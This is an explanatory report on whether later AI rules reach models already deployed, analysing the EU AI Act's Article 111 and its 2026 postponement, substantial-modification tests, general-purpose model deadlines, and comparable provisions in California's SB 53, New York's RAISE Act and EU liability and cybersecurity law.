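# Whether Later AI Rules Can Reach Models Already Deployed, and What Delay Does

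## What it means for a rule to come after the model

Laws and standards for artificial intelligence (AI) take effect on a set date, and people are usually already using the systems they concern by then. If lawmakers postpone that date, more systems come into use before the rule takes effect. The rule's wording determines whether it applies to those systems. Even if it does, it can change something only if someone is still able to alter or withdraw them.

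The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of worked examples, describes a hiring tool sold in the European Union that compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data and gives recruiters a list of the "top 5 candidates". The recruiters may overrule it, but its scores are a primary input to their choice, and it could push candidates of one gender, or candidates with disabilities, down the list or off it. That makes it a *high-risk system* under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. The Act uses this term for AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of a regulated product. The Act's requirements for such hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027.

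So suppose a company first sells its tool to private employers in the spring of 2027. When December comes, the new requirements do not apply to it, and they will not until the company significantly changes the design. A rival whose identical tool goes on sale in January 2028 must meet all of them from the first day. (Neither tool is outside the law in the meantime. EU data-protection rules, for one, cover both throughout.)

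There are three separate questions in that example, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The effect of a delay depends partly on what companies release in the *interim*, the time between the date a rule was due to apply and the date it does apply. Here the interim is sixteen months. The delay harms job applicants very little if a company sells exactly the tool it would have sold under the rule, which a careful company may do but a careless one may not.

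Another question is whether competition makes those releases worse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the usual worry that a firm holding a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. A cut-off date may add a separate incentive to rush, since a company planning to launch in January 2028 has an obvious reason to make its first sale in November 2027 instead. The incentive alone is not evidence that any company acts on it.

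How long a bad release remains a problem depends on whether the later rule covers models already released and whether anyone can still change them. Even a large number of careless releases is a temporary problem if the rule covers all of them from the day it applies and their makers can fix them. But a single bad release can matter for years if no rule covers it or nobody can change it.

### From adoption to enforcement

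A rule gains force in stages, so the year an AI law "came in" can refer to any one of those stages. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have been through all of them. The Act uses this term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models.

| Stage | What changes | The AI Act's GPAI duties |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Lawmakers sign the final text | 13 June 2024 |
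| Entry into force | The text becomes valid law, though its duties may still lie ahead | 1 August 2024 |
| Date of application | A given duty starts to bind | 2 August 2025 |
| Start of enforcement | Authorities can punish a breach | 2 August 2026 |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, in the year before enforcement the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, offered to work closely with companies that had signed a voluntary code of practice. It also offered to treat their incomplete compliance with the code as good faith. Fines became possible only after that year.

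The gap between entry into force and application has a purpose too. Companies know what is coming and do not yet have to do it, which gives engineers time to read a requirement and build to it. (It also gives everyone time to lobby.)

A postponement normally changes the date a rule applies, but not the earlier stages. The AI Act has been in force since 2024, and its high-risk requirements have been public the whole time. The European Union signed the postponement on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before those requirements would have started to apply.

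Not every *governance instrument* (any binding or voluntary rule for AI, from a treaty to a company's own safety policy) goes through this sequence. A company can adopt a safety policy and begin following it, or drop it, on the same day.

### Who holds the copy

A *deployed model* is one that people outside its developer can already use. Much in EU law depends on *placing on the market*, the first time a system or model becomes available in the Union. The European Commission counts a download, a cloud service and integration into an application as ways of doing this. They differ greatly in how the model can be changed later, because different parties hold the copies.

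A *hosted model* runs on computers its developer controls. Users reach it over the internet, either through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. The weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves, stay on those computers. The developer can therefore give every user a retrained version the same day it is ready, or end everyone's access by switching the model off.

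Many people use a model through a product instead. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A hiring tool may well be such a system, and its seller may have had no part in training the underlying model. If the product calls a hosted model, the developer's correction reaches it directly. If the product carries its own copy, say in a car or on an employer's server, the seller has to issue an update and the customer has to install it, and neither is guaranteed. Repairs to systems in use also tend to disrupt the work that depends on them.

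An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, keep, alter and run. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one.

### Four ways to treat what already exists

Lawmakers have four basic options when they write a rule for a field where systems are already in use, and the AI Act uses all four.

- *Grandfathering* exempts what already existed when the rule began to apply, for good or until it changes. The hiring tool from spring 2027 gets this treatment.
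- A *release-triggered duty* arises only when someone releases a new or substantially changed model. If the seller significantly redesigns that hiring tool in 2029, it must then comply in full.
- A *catch-up deadline* is a later date by which existing systems must also comply. GPAI models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027.
- A *continuing duty* binds a company or user for as long as a system is on offer or in use, whenever it came out. The Act's list of prohibited practices works this way: the European Commission (2025) states that it applies to all AI systems, whatever their release date.

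Grandfathering and release-triggered duties tend to occur together, because a rule that covers only new releases implicitly exempts old ones. The exemption lasts only while the design stays the same, so a seller who wants to improve an old tool has a reason not to.

A duty triggered by revision also works unevenly across forms of deployment. Developers revise hosted models often, and one of those revisions may eventually be large enough to trigger the duty, while an unmodified copy on a customer's server may never trigger it. A catch-up deadline or a continuing duty would formally cover that copy, but either works only if someone is still able to carry it out. The effect of a rule therefore depends on both its wording and the form of deployment.

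### Collingridge's dilemma

Much of the argument about when to regulate goes back to *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. He argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they know too little then about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the other half of his argument: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design would have been simple to change in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

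Control becomes slow partly because of the money already spent and partly because of the people involved. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, emphasizes the groups that form around a technology as it spreads. By the time the harm is clear, these groups have an interest in the technology's continued use, and they resist control.

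The AI Act illustrates the trouble with legislating early. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Commission proposed the law in 2021 and that the Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on GPAI models, among other changes. Had the proposal become law at once, it would have lacked the chapter that now governs large language models, which is a reason to wait. But *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that where risks cascade through a complex system, a later and better-informed intervention may no longer work. Bengio and colleagues call this bind the "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not help, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

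Taken literally, the dilemma would make control impossible at any time, and Collingridge did not believe that. Genus and Stirling list the remedies Collingridge proposed, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment before it hardens. They also stress corrigibility, the ease with which people can correct a decision once it proves wrong. A system of many small units, on this view, leaves more room for manoeuvre than dependence on a few large ones. (General-purpose AI has gone the other way. A small number of models now sits beneath applications in healthcare, finance and education.)

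The historical record is also more encouraging than the theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges that regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up, but finds that controls did eventually catch up with well-understood risks. The article counts this pattern as success only if nothing irreversible happens while the rule lags, which is an important condition for AI. It also lists the kinds of risk that regulators have handled worst, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose models well.

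The hiring tool is different because discrimination in recruitment is a familiar harm. The EU said it postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and ignorance of the harm was not the reason. So a postponement need not be an instance of Collingridge's dilemma. This one does not quite fit the "pacing problem" either, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses alongside the dilemma and describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. The EU's institutions had already produced the law but lacked the apparatus for complying with it. A duty may protect people less than its start date suggests if companies do not yet know how to meet it.

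### The unreachable share

Collingridge wrote about control that becomes expensive, but with AI some control may be impossible. The *unreachable share* is the part of the harm from systems deployed in the interim that a later rule cannot prevent. The reason may be legal, because a system is exempt from the rule, or technical, because the rule covers a system that nobody can change or withdraw.

Harm that occurs before a rule applies should be counted separately from the unreachable share, which concerns what the same systems do after that date. No later rule can undo the earlier harm, and it grows the longer the rule takes to apply.

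Suppose that systems released in some interim will cause 100 units of harm after the rule starts to apply (the numbers are invented). Exempt systems account for 40 of them. Of the other 60, a quarter, or 15, comes from copies that nobody is in a position to alter. The unreachable share is then 55 in 100. In symbols, if *e* is the exempt fraction and *t* is the fraction of the remaining harm that is technically out of reach, the share is

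*u* = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *t*

which here gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. Now let the legislature abolish the exemption, so that *e* falls to zero. If the same quarter of the formerly exempt harm is also technically out of reach, the share drops to 0.25 and stops there. Lawmakers can shrink the legal part whenever they like, by adding a catch-up deadline for instance. The technical part depends mostly on how the developer chose to release the model, and better drafting will not bring it down.

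A large share of the harm can still be a small amount. If users abandon old models within months, there may be little harm for the rule to miss, and preventing 55 per cent of it would not justify much legislative effort. The missed harm could be much greater with a tool that employers buy once and run for years. The rule can prevent the remaining 45 units only if companies comply and authorities enforce it.

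Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions, each useful for different things. Legal texts establish which systems a rule covers. Formal models from economics and game theory show when waiting is worthwhile and when rivals rush, under assumptions that readers may reject. Researchers have measured the effects of late rules and exemptions in other regulated industries, but those measurements are not about AI. The record of AI companies concerns the right technology, but it offers no comparison case in which the rule arrived on time. Cases in which authorities acted against AI systems already in use prove that a rule can sometimes reach them. It is harder to learn from these cases how often a rule cannot, because an authority that expects to fail may never open one.

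## The text of the EU AI Act on systems and models already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act sets the rules for AI that is already on sale or in use when a duty begins. The European Union rewrote part of it in July 2026, in the regulation usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the high-risk requirements. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording together. The article now has four paragraphs, and a company's duties for an old system depend heavily on which one covers it.

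| Already on the market | Released before | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI components of the EU's own large IT systems (paragraph 1) | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring (paragraph 2) | 2 December 2027; originally 2 August 2026 | Nothing, until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (paragraph 2) | 2 August 2028; originally 2 August 2026 | Nothing, until the design changes significantly |
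| High-risk systems intended for public authorities (paragraph 2) | The same dates as other high-risk systems | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| General-purpose AI models (paragraph 3) | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (paragraph 4, new) | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

None of this affects the Act's prohibited practices, which since 2 December 2026 have included a ban on "nudifier" systems.

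AI systems in EU-wide databases, which deal with matters such as borders and visas, have until December 2030. Ordinary public authorities, such as a town hall that uses a tool to score benefit claims, have until 2 August 2030. The two dates are easy to confuse, and *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) gives the December date for public authorities. In *Recital 177*, on the European Commission's site, lawmakers gave public accountability as their reason for setting a deadline for both groups.

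The deadline for marking AI-generated output is the only one in the table that has already passed. *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to give existing generators until 2 February 2027. Lawmakers cut the extra time from six months to four.

### Why the high-risk dates moved

The sixteen-month delay for hiring tools and other listed uses is the longer of two. For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus moved the date of application by twelve months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. (Published counts of the longer delay vary from fifteen to seventeen months.)

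The European Union gave its reasons in the regulation's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles. Standards and national authorities were both running late, and lawmakers concluded that keeping the August 2026 date risked an unjustified rise in costs.

A harmonised standard is a technical document that turns a legal requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into steps an engineer can follow. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce these documents by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

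Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the debate puts too much blame on the standards. She points out that standards are voluntary and that a company may prove compliance in other ways. The law cannot work without an enforcement structure in each member state, however, and governments were late in setting these up.

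The Commission first proposed letting the rules start early if the standards were ready. On the day of the proposal, Caroli noticed that this would give a company that wanted more time a reason to slow the standards down. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead.

Lawmakers could also have delayed the rules without moving the cut-off for the exemption. Under the original Act, the rules for AI in regulated products were to start in August 2027, but only systems on the market before August 2026 were exempt. The maker of a medical device first sold in March 2027 would therefore have had to follow the rules from that August, at least for the units it went on selling. The Omnibus sets the cut-off at the date the rules start to apply. For AI in regulated products, it delays the rules by twelve months but exempts another twenty-four months of releases.

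The change matters just as much for hiring tools and other listed uses, because under the original Act, no system first sold in the interim would have qualified for the exemption.

The deadline for public authorities did not change. Their suppliers used to have four years between the start of the high-risk rules and that deadline, but for listed uses they now have two years and eight months.

(One bit of drafting is untidy. The amended paragraph 2 refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", as though there were only one, while Article 113 sets several. The sensible reading, which recital 39 supports, is that each class of system has the date on which its own rules start.)

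### One sale before the cut-off

The original Act left open whether the exemption applies to each individual copy or to the product as a whole. Recital 39 of the Omnibus applies it to the product. If a company lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off, it may keep selling other units of the same "type and model" with no new duties or extra certification, as long as the design stays the same.

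This is unusual because under EU product law each unit normally has to meet the rules in force when it reaches the market. A toaster put on the market next year has to meet next year's rules, even if its maker sold an identical one last year. Van Eecke and Eastwood called the clarification "a significant divergence" when it was still a proposal.

The exemption's effect on software is large because extra copies cost almost nothing to make. A company could sell its tool to one customer in November 2027 and to a thousand more in 2029, and all of those copies would be exempt. The number of exempt copies on the cut-off date therefore does not limit how much harm will fall outside the rule.

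A company can place a system on the market without charging for it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds it unclear when private previews and live tests of new versions count as release and when they are still development. Companies would normally prefer them to count as development, since release brings duties. But if a small preview took place just before a cut-off, a company might well insist that it was a market release, so that the system counts as already on the market.

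The first unit must be lawful, so a tool that breaks data-protection law on the day of its release presumably does not qualify. The rule about units appears only in the recital, while the binding paragraph refers to systems "placed on the market or put into service". Courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not treat them as binding, so a court could in principle read the paragraph more narrowly, although that would contradict a very explicit statement of what lawmakers meant.

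The exemption applies to "operators", a term that in the Act includes both the company that made a hiring tool and the employer who uses it. The employer is therefore also exempt from its own duties under the high-risk rules, such as arranging for competent people to oversee the tool.

### When an update ends the exemption

Whether the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market depends on what counts as a significant change. The phrase seems to come from safety rules for products such as lifts and toys. A manufacturer can leave a lift's design unchanged for ten years, but software is almost always changed within ten weeks.

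Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements before it goes on sale). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

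Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider worked them out in advance and had them assessed and documented at the start. *Recital 128* repeats this exception but is stricter about other changes, giving a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A lot of ordinary software goes through such changes every few years.

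The definition works reasonably well for a system that has passed an assessment, because a later change can be compared with what was foreseen in that assessment. An exempt system was never assessed, so it has no such baseline. Schnurr makes this point about general-purpose AI systems, but it seems to apply equally to old high-risk systems.

There are at least two ways to fill the gap. On a strict reading, none of the changes to an exempt tool were foreseen, so any change that bears on accuracy, bias or human oversight ends the exemption. The exception for learning systems would not apply, since it requires an assessment that never took place. This reading would bring most actively maintained tools under the Act within a year or two. On a lenient reading, an authority would check whether the tool has changed beyond what the provider's own design documents allow for, which could keep these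 tools outside the Act for as long as anyone sells them.

Suppose a company finds that its exempt tool ranks women too low, and retrains it to fix the problem. The retraining clearly affects the tool's performance on something the requirements cover. If any such effect counts as a substantial modification, the repair subjects the company to the full set of duties. The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, uses a narrower test. As Schnurr summarises it, the test is whether a change takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. A repair that only lowers the risk would not count as a substantial modification under that test. Lawmakers borrowed the concept from this body of law, so the repaired tool probably stays exempt, but the wording of Article 3(23) does not guarantee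 it.

Small updates raise a different problem. Twenty-four monthly updates may each be trivial and still add up to a different tool. Schnurr suggests a periodic check on whether a series of minor changes has become a substantial one, and would otherwise keep routine maintenance outside the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. (CERRE, the think tank behind the paper, had support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The views are Schnurr's own.)

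That advice makes good sense for a tool that has already passed an assessment, because leniency only saves the company from repeating it. But the same leniency would let an exempt tool avoid assessment entirely. The AI Office was working on guidelines about substantial modification in June 2026, and these could distinguish the two cases.

### The hiring tool, with dates

Suppose a company sells its hiring tool for the first time on 12 April 2027, to a supermarket chain. The tool is exempt when the high-risk rules start in December 2027. During 2028 the company sells the same version to three hundred other private employers, who are exempt as well.

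Then it starts making changes. Schnurr works through a very similar case, a retailer's tool for screening job applications, and much of ordinary practice turns out to fall in the grey area.

The retailer might start using the tool to judge its own staff for promotion, feed it attendance records and add a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr thinks such a change in purpose, data and functions is likely to be substantial where the original assessment did not anticipate it, and the tool would presumably lose its exemption.

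Retraining is harder to classify. Suppose the tool is retrained from scratch every few months on the latest twelve months of applications. The data is of the same kind as before, but the results may shift slightly between demographic groups. A company with an assessed tool can include this routine in its assessment and need not revisit it, but the exempt company has no assessment in which to include it.

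An employer can also change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the tool's built-in settings. This changes who gets interviews without any new code or training. If it counted as a substantial modification, the employer would legally become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on all the duties of one. It seems unlikely that lawmakers intended a settings change to have this effect, but the text does not rule it out.

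Finally, the vendor may replace the tool's large language model with a newer one, which changes the tool's accuracy a good deal. Schnurr leaves this open too. This change may matter most in practice, because the vendor does not always have a choice. If the tool calls a hosted model and the model's developer retires it, the vendor has to switch to another one, and an exemption that looked permanent could end because of another company's decision.

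If the vendor also markets the tool to city councils, it must bring the tool into compliance by 2 August 2030, whether or not it has changed anything. A vendor with both public and private customers may find it cheaper to upgrade them all at once than to maintain a compliant version and an exempt one. People applying for jobs with private employers would then benefit from the deadline too, though it does not require the vendor to upgrade the tool for those employers.

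### A fixed deadline for general-purpose models

Paragraph 3 gives providers of older general-purpose models until August 2027 to comply, whether or not the models have changed. Their duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

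The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the Act's duties for these models in more detail. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these duties and has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission will not require providers of older models to carry out retraining or "unlearning" where that is technically or economically infeasible and the provider justifies this in its documentation. (Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a finished model, which is difficult to do well.) Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that a provider who lacks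 some of the required information must disclose the gap and explain it. This is a sensible concession to companies that kept poor records in 2023, but it means that a model may be unchanged after the deadline. Its provider may still have to produce more paperwork and, if the model poses systemic risk, continue working on safety.

The guidelines also define what counts as the same model, and the definition depends on who makes the change. The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities, as part of the same model, whether before or after release. So a provider can improve an old model substantially in 2026 without losing its extra time, which is the reverse of the rule for high-risk systems. On the guidelines' wording, a company could even build what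 its customers regard as a new product on an old pre-training run and keep the extra time, but it would still have to comply by August 2027.

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a modest amount of extra data, normally uses far less.

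A company can check the threshold with simple arithmetic, but the threshold can miss large changes in a model's behaviour, because a small amount of training can cause them. A report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) discusses measuring the change in behaviour directly, as one part of deciding when a modified model has become a new one.

### The AI Office's powers before August 2027

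Since enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to request information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, demand measures to reduce risks, or order a recall. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

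It is not obvious whether these powers already reach models from before August 2025. From August 2026 to August 2027, the Commission can punish breaches while providers of older models still have time to comply. It surely cannot fine one of these providers during that year for having no training-data summary, since the summary is not yet due.

The AI Office could arguably examine a dangerous older model today, because paragraph 3 postpones providers' obligations but does not mention the Commission's powers. Article 92 allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks as well as to check compliance. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model.

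A provider's lawyers would reply that answering such a request is one of "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", and that paragraph 3 gives the provider until August 2027 to meet all of them. The first reading fits the purpose of the risk powers better, since a model can pose a risk before that deadline. But it is an interpretation, and a provider with enough at stake might challenge it in court.

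The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role in supervising AI *systems*, as distinct from models. It made the Office the sole supervisor of systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as regulated products and certain systems of police forces and banks. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. So a chatbot from a large AI developer normally falls under the AI Office, while an independent vendor's hiring tool stays with a national authority, even if it runs on the same model.

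For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to provide access to its system and explain how it works, and make a company's promises legally binding. If a company ignores a decision, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. It can also withdraw a system from the market. These powers enforce the Act's duties, so they add little against a hiring tool that is exempt from those duties.

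### A chatbot model from July 2025

A hypothetical company releases a large language model on 10 July 2025, through an API and in its own chatbot. If it had released the model just over three weeks later, it would have had to comply with the Act's rules for such models immediately.

- **2 August 2025.** The duties for general-purpose models start to apply. Because this model was already available, its provider has two more years.
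- **February 2026.** The company trains the model further on user feedback, improves its reasoning and gives it a new version number. On the Commission's view it is still the same model, with the same deadline.
- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's enforcement powers begin, with the uncertainty about older models just described.
- **2 December 2026.** The chatbot must mark the text and images it produces as artificial. This duty attaches to the system, so the extra time for the model is irrelevant.
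- **March 2027.** The company releases a successor from a new pre-training run. That is a new model, and the duties apply to it from the first day.
- **2 August 2027.** The old model must comply too, if the company still offers it.

Under the condition in the last entry, the company will probably never have to produce the documents if it retires the old model in June 2027. That would do little harm if nobody was still using the model. But copies of an open-weight model would remain in use after the company stopped offering it. These copies are covered in a later section.

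An old model can also be part of a new system. If another firm builds a recruiting tool on the July 2025 model and first sells it in January 2028, the tool is a new high-risk system and must meet all the requirements, however old the model is. Schnurr is less sure about an employer that gives all its staff a general chatbot, which some of them use to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear whether the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and, if so, when.

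### The argument over the exemption

Critics object most to combining a delay with an exemption. In interviews with Soares, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and "a weak spot". Caroli gave the example that a hiring system put on the market before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, predicted that a large part of the high-risk systems released before that date would never have to comply.

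Caroli's statement is correct for private employers under the final text. Vranken's is a forecast about how many systems will stay unchanged, and it depends on what counts as a significant change, which is unsettled. If authorities take the strict reading, most well-maintained tools will come under the Act fairly soon, and those left outside will be the ones nobody updates, which may well be the worse ones.

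*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, makes a similar complaint and adds that the delay gives companies a reason to sell early. Lagodinsky and Vranken also expect companies to sell early, and a later section covers whether companies have done so. EDRi also disputes that postponement improves legal certainty. Companies have to prepare either way, and EDRi thinks timely guidance and properly funded authorities would have helped them more.

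The defence has two parts, which people tend to conflate, and the first concerns the date. Companies could not reasonably build to standards that did not exist, and many countries had no working authority to ask. Caroli's point that standards are voluntary weakens this somewhat, but a small firm that has to devise its own proof of compliance must spend money on it and may get it wrong. Guidance was also late. The Commission did not open its consultation on which systems count as high-risk until 19 May 2026. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) remarks that industry got the guidance it had been asking for in the same week as the longer deadlines.

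Some who find the rules too heavy doubt that the delay will help. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's problems lie in its design and that a company waiting for a standard may still be waiting when the new date arrives. The worry about waiting was reasonable, because only one standard had been published by October 2026, fourteen months before the new date.

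Lawmakers defended the exemption itself in Recital 177, citing legal certainty, the time companies need to adapt and the continued use of systems that people already rely on. These reasons have some merit. Several of the high-risk requirements concern how a company builds a system, including the data it trains on and the records it keeps. A company that did not keep those records in 2026 cannot easily produce them in 2028, and an employer who bought a lawful tool would be annoyed to lose it suddenly.

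But missing standards cannot justify a permanent exemption, because the standards will presumably appear eventually. A catch-up deadline a few years after they do would give companies the same certainty and the same time to adapt. The Act already includes such a deadline for suppliers of public authorities, whom lawmakers expect to bring their old high-risk systems into line by August 2030. A hiring tool is no harder to fix when a supermarket uses it than when a city council does. Lawmakers justified the difference by citing accountability to the public, which explains why they were strict with public bodies but does not show that private companies could not have met the same date.

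## How other laws and bills treat systems already in use

Under the AI Act, a private employer's hiring tool can be exempt from the high-risk rules because of when its maker first sold it. Lawmakers elsewhere have often tied their rules to a different event, such as a hiring decision or a developer's discovery of an accident. This choice can matter more to whether a law covers old systems than any clause written about them.

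### Frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Under its best-known duty, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A model that was already on offer in December 2025 needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it.

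SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" and instead requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. A developer could set a very high threshold, but that threshold would be public.

Large developers have a continuing duty to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers their frontier models, with no exception for old ones. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The reporting duty covers a model from 2025 even if thousands of people have since downloaded its weights, but the developer may never hear about an accident on someone else's server.

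How much protection this gives against an old model depends on what the developer writes in its framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Going by the text, a company could promise to test each model thoroughly before release and could then never test it again. The annual review that the Act requires covers the framework, not the models. The definition of an incident is also narrow, mostly limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophes with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

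An older model can also come under SB 53 through further training, because the law adds the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. For example, if a developer trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 and uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it in 2026, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model then becomes a frontier model, even though neither stage alone would have crossed the threshold.

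A separate California law on training data applies to systems already in use. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters' site, developers of generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 had until 1 January 2026 to publish documentation about the data they trained on. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the law covers practically every current chatbot. The requirement is fairly easy to meet because a developer can describe old training data without changing the model.

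New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and largely follows SB 53. According to Davis Polk, it requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks. They must also report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The word "operating" would seem to include an old model that is still in service.

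New York lawmakers weakened the RAISE Act when they delayed its enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Among other changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers moved enforcement to January 2027, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and adopted California's revenue threshold. A developer that operates in both states now benefits from having one set of concepts to learn.

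### Older products in EU liability and cybersecurity law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Article 2 limits the directive to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

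The difference matters most in court, where a judge applying the new directive can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Someone injured by an older AI product in 2029 has neither advantage under the 1985 directive, and may first have to argue that software is a product.

Under Recital 40 of the new directive, a product counts as newly available when an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies it. So a dosing program released in November 2026 probably comes under the directive if its maker rebuilds it in 2028. Discrimination does not by itself give rise to a claim under the directive, so a rejected job applicant gains nothing whether or not the system has been modified.

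The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for connected hardware and software. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Article 69 exempts products already on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies them. The AI Act treats private hiring tools in much the same way.

But Article 69 makes an exception for reporting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, even for their older products. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem. They must also tell affected users about it and, where necessary, what they can do.

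Lawmakers thus separated what a company can still do for an old product from what it would have had to do at the design stage. The maker of a 2025 product can no longer change how it was designed, but it can still report a break-in. This leaves a gap, because the Act's duty to fix vulnerabilities is one of the requirements that older products are exempt from. Their makers may therefore have to report a flaw without any duty under the Act to repair it.

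Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a tool also depends on how it is deployed. A hiring tool installed on an employer's server is a product under the Act, but one that the employer reaches only through a website is generally a service, which the Act does not cover.

### Duties tied to the decision or the service

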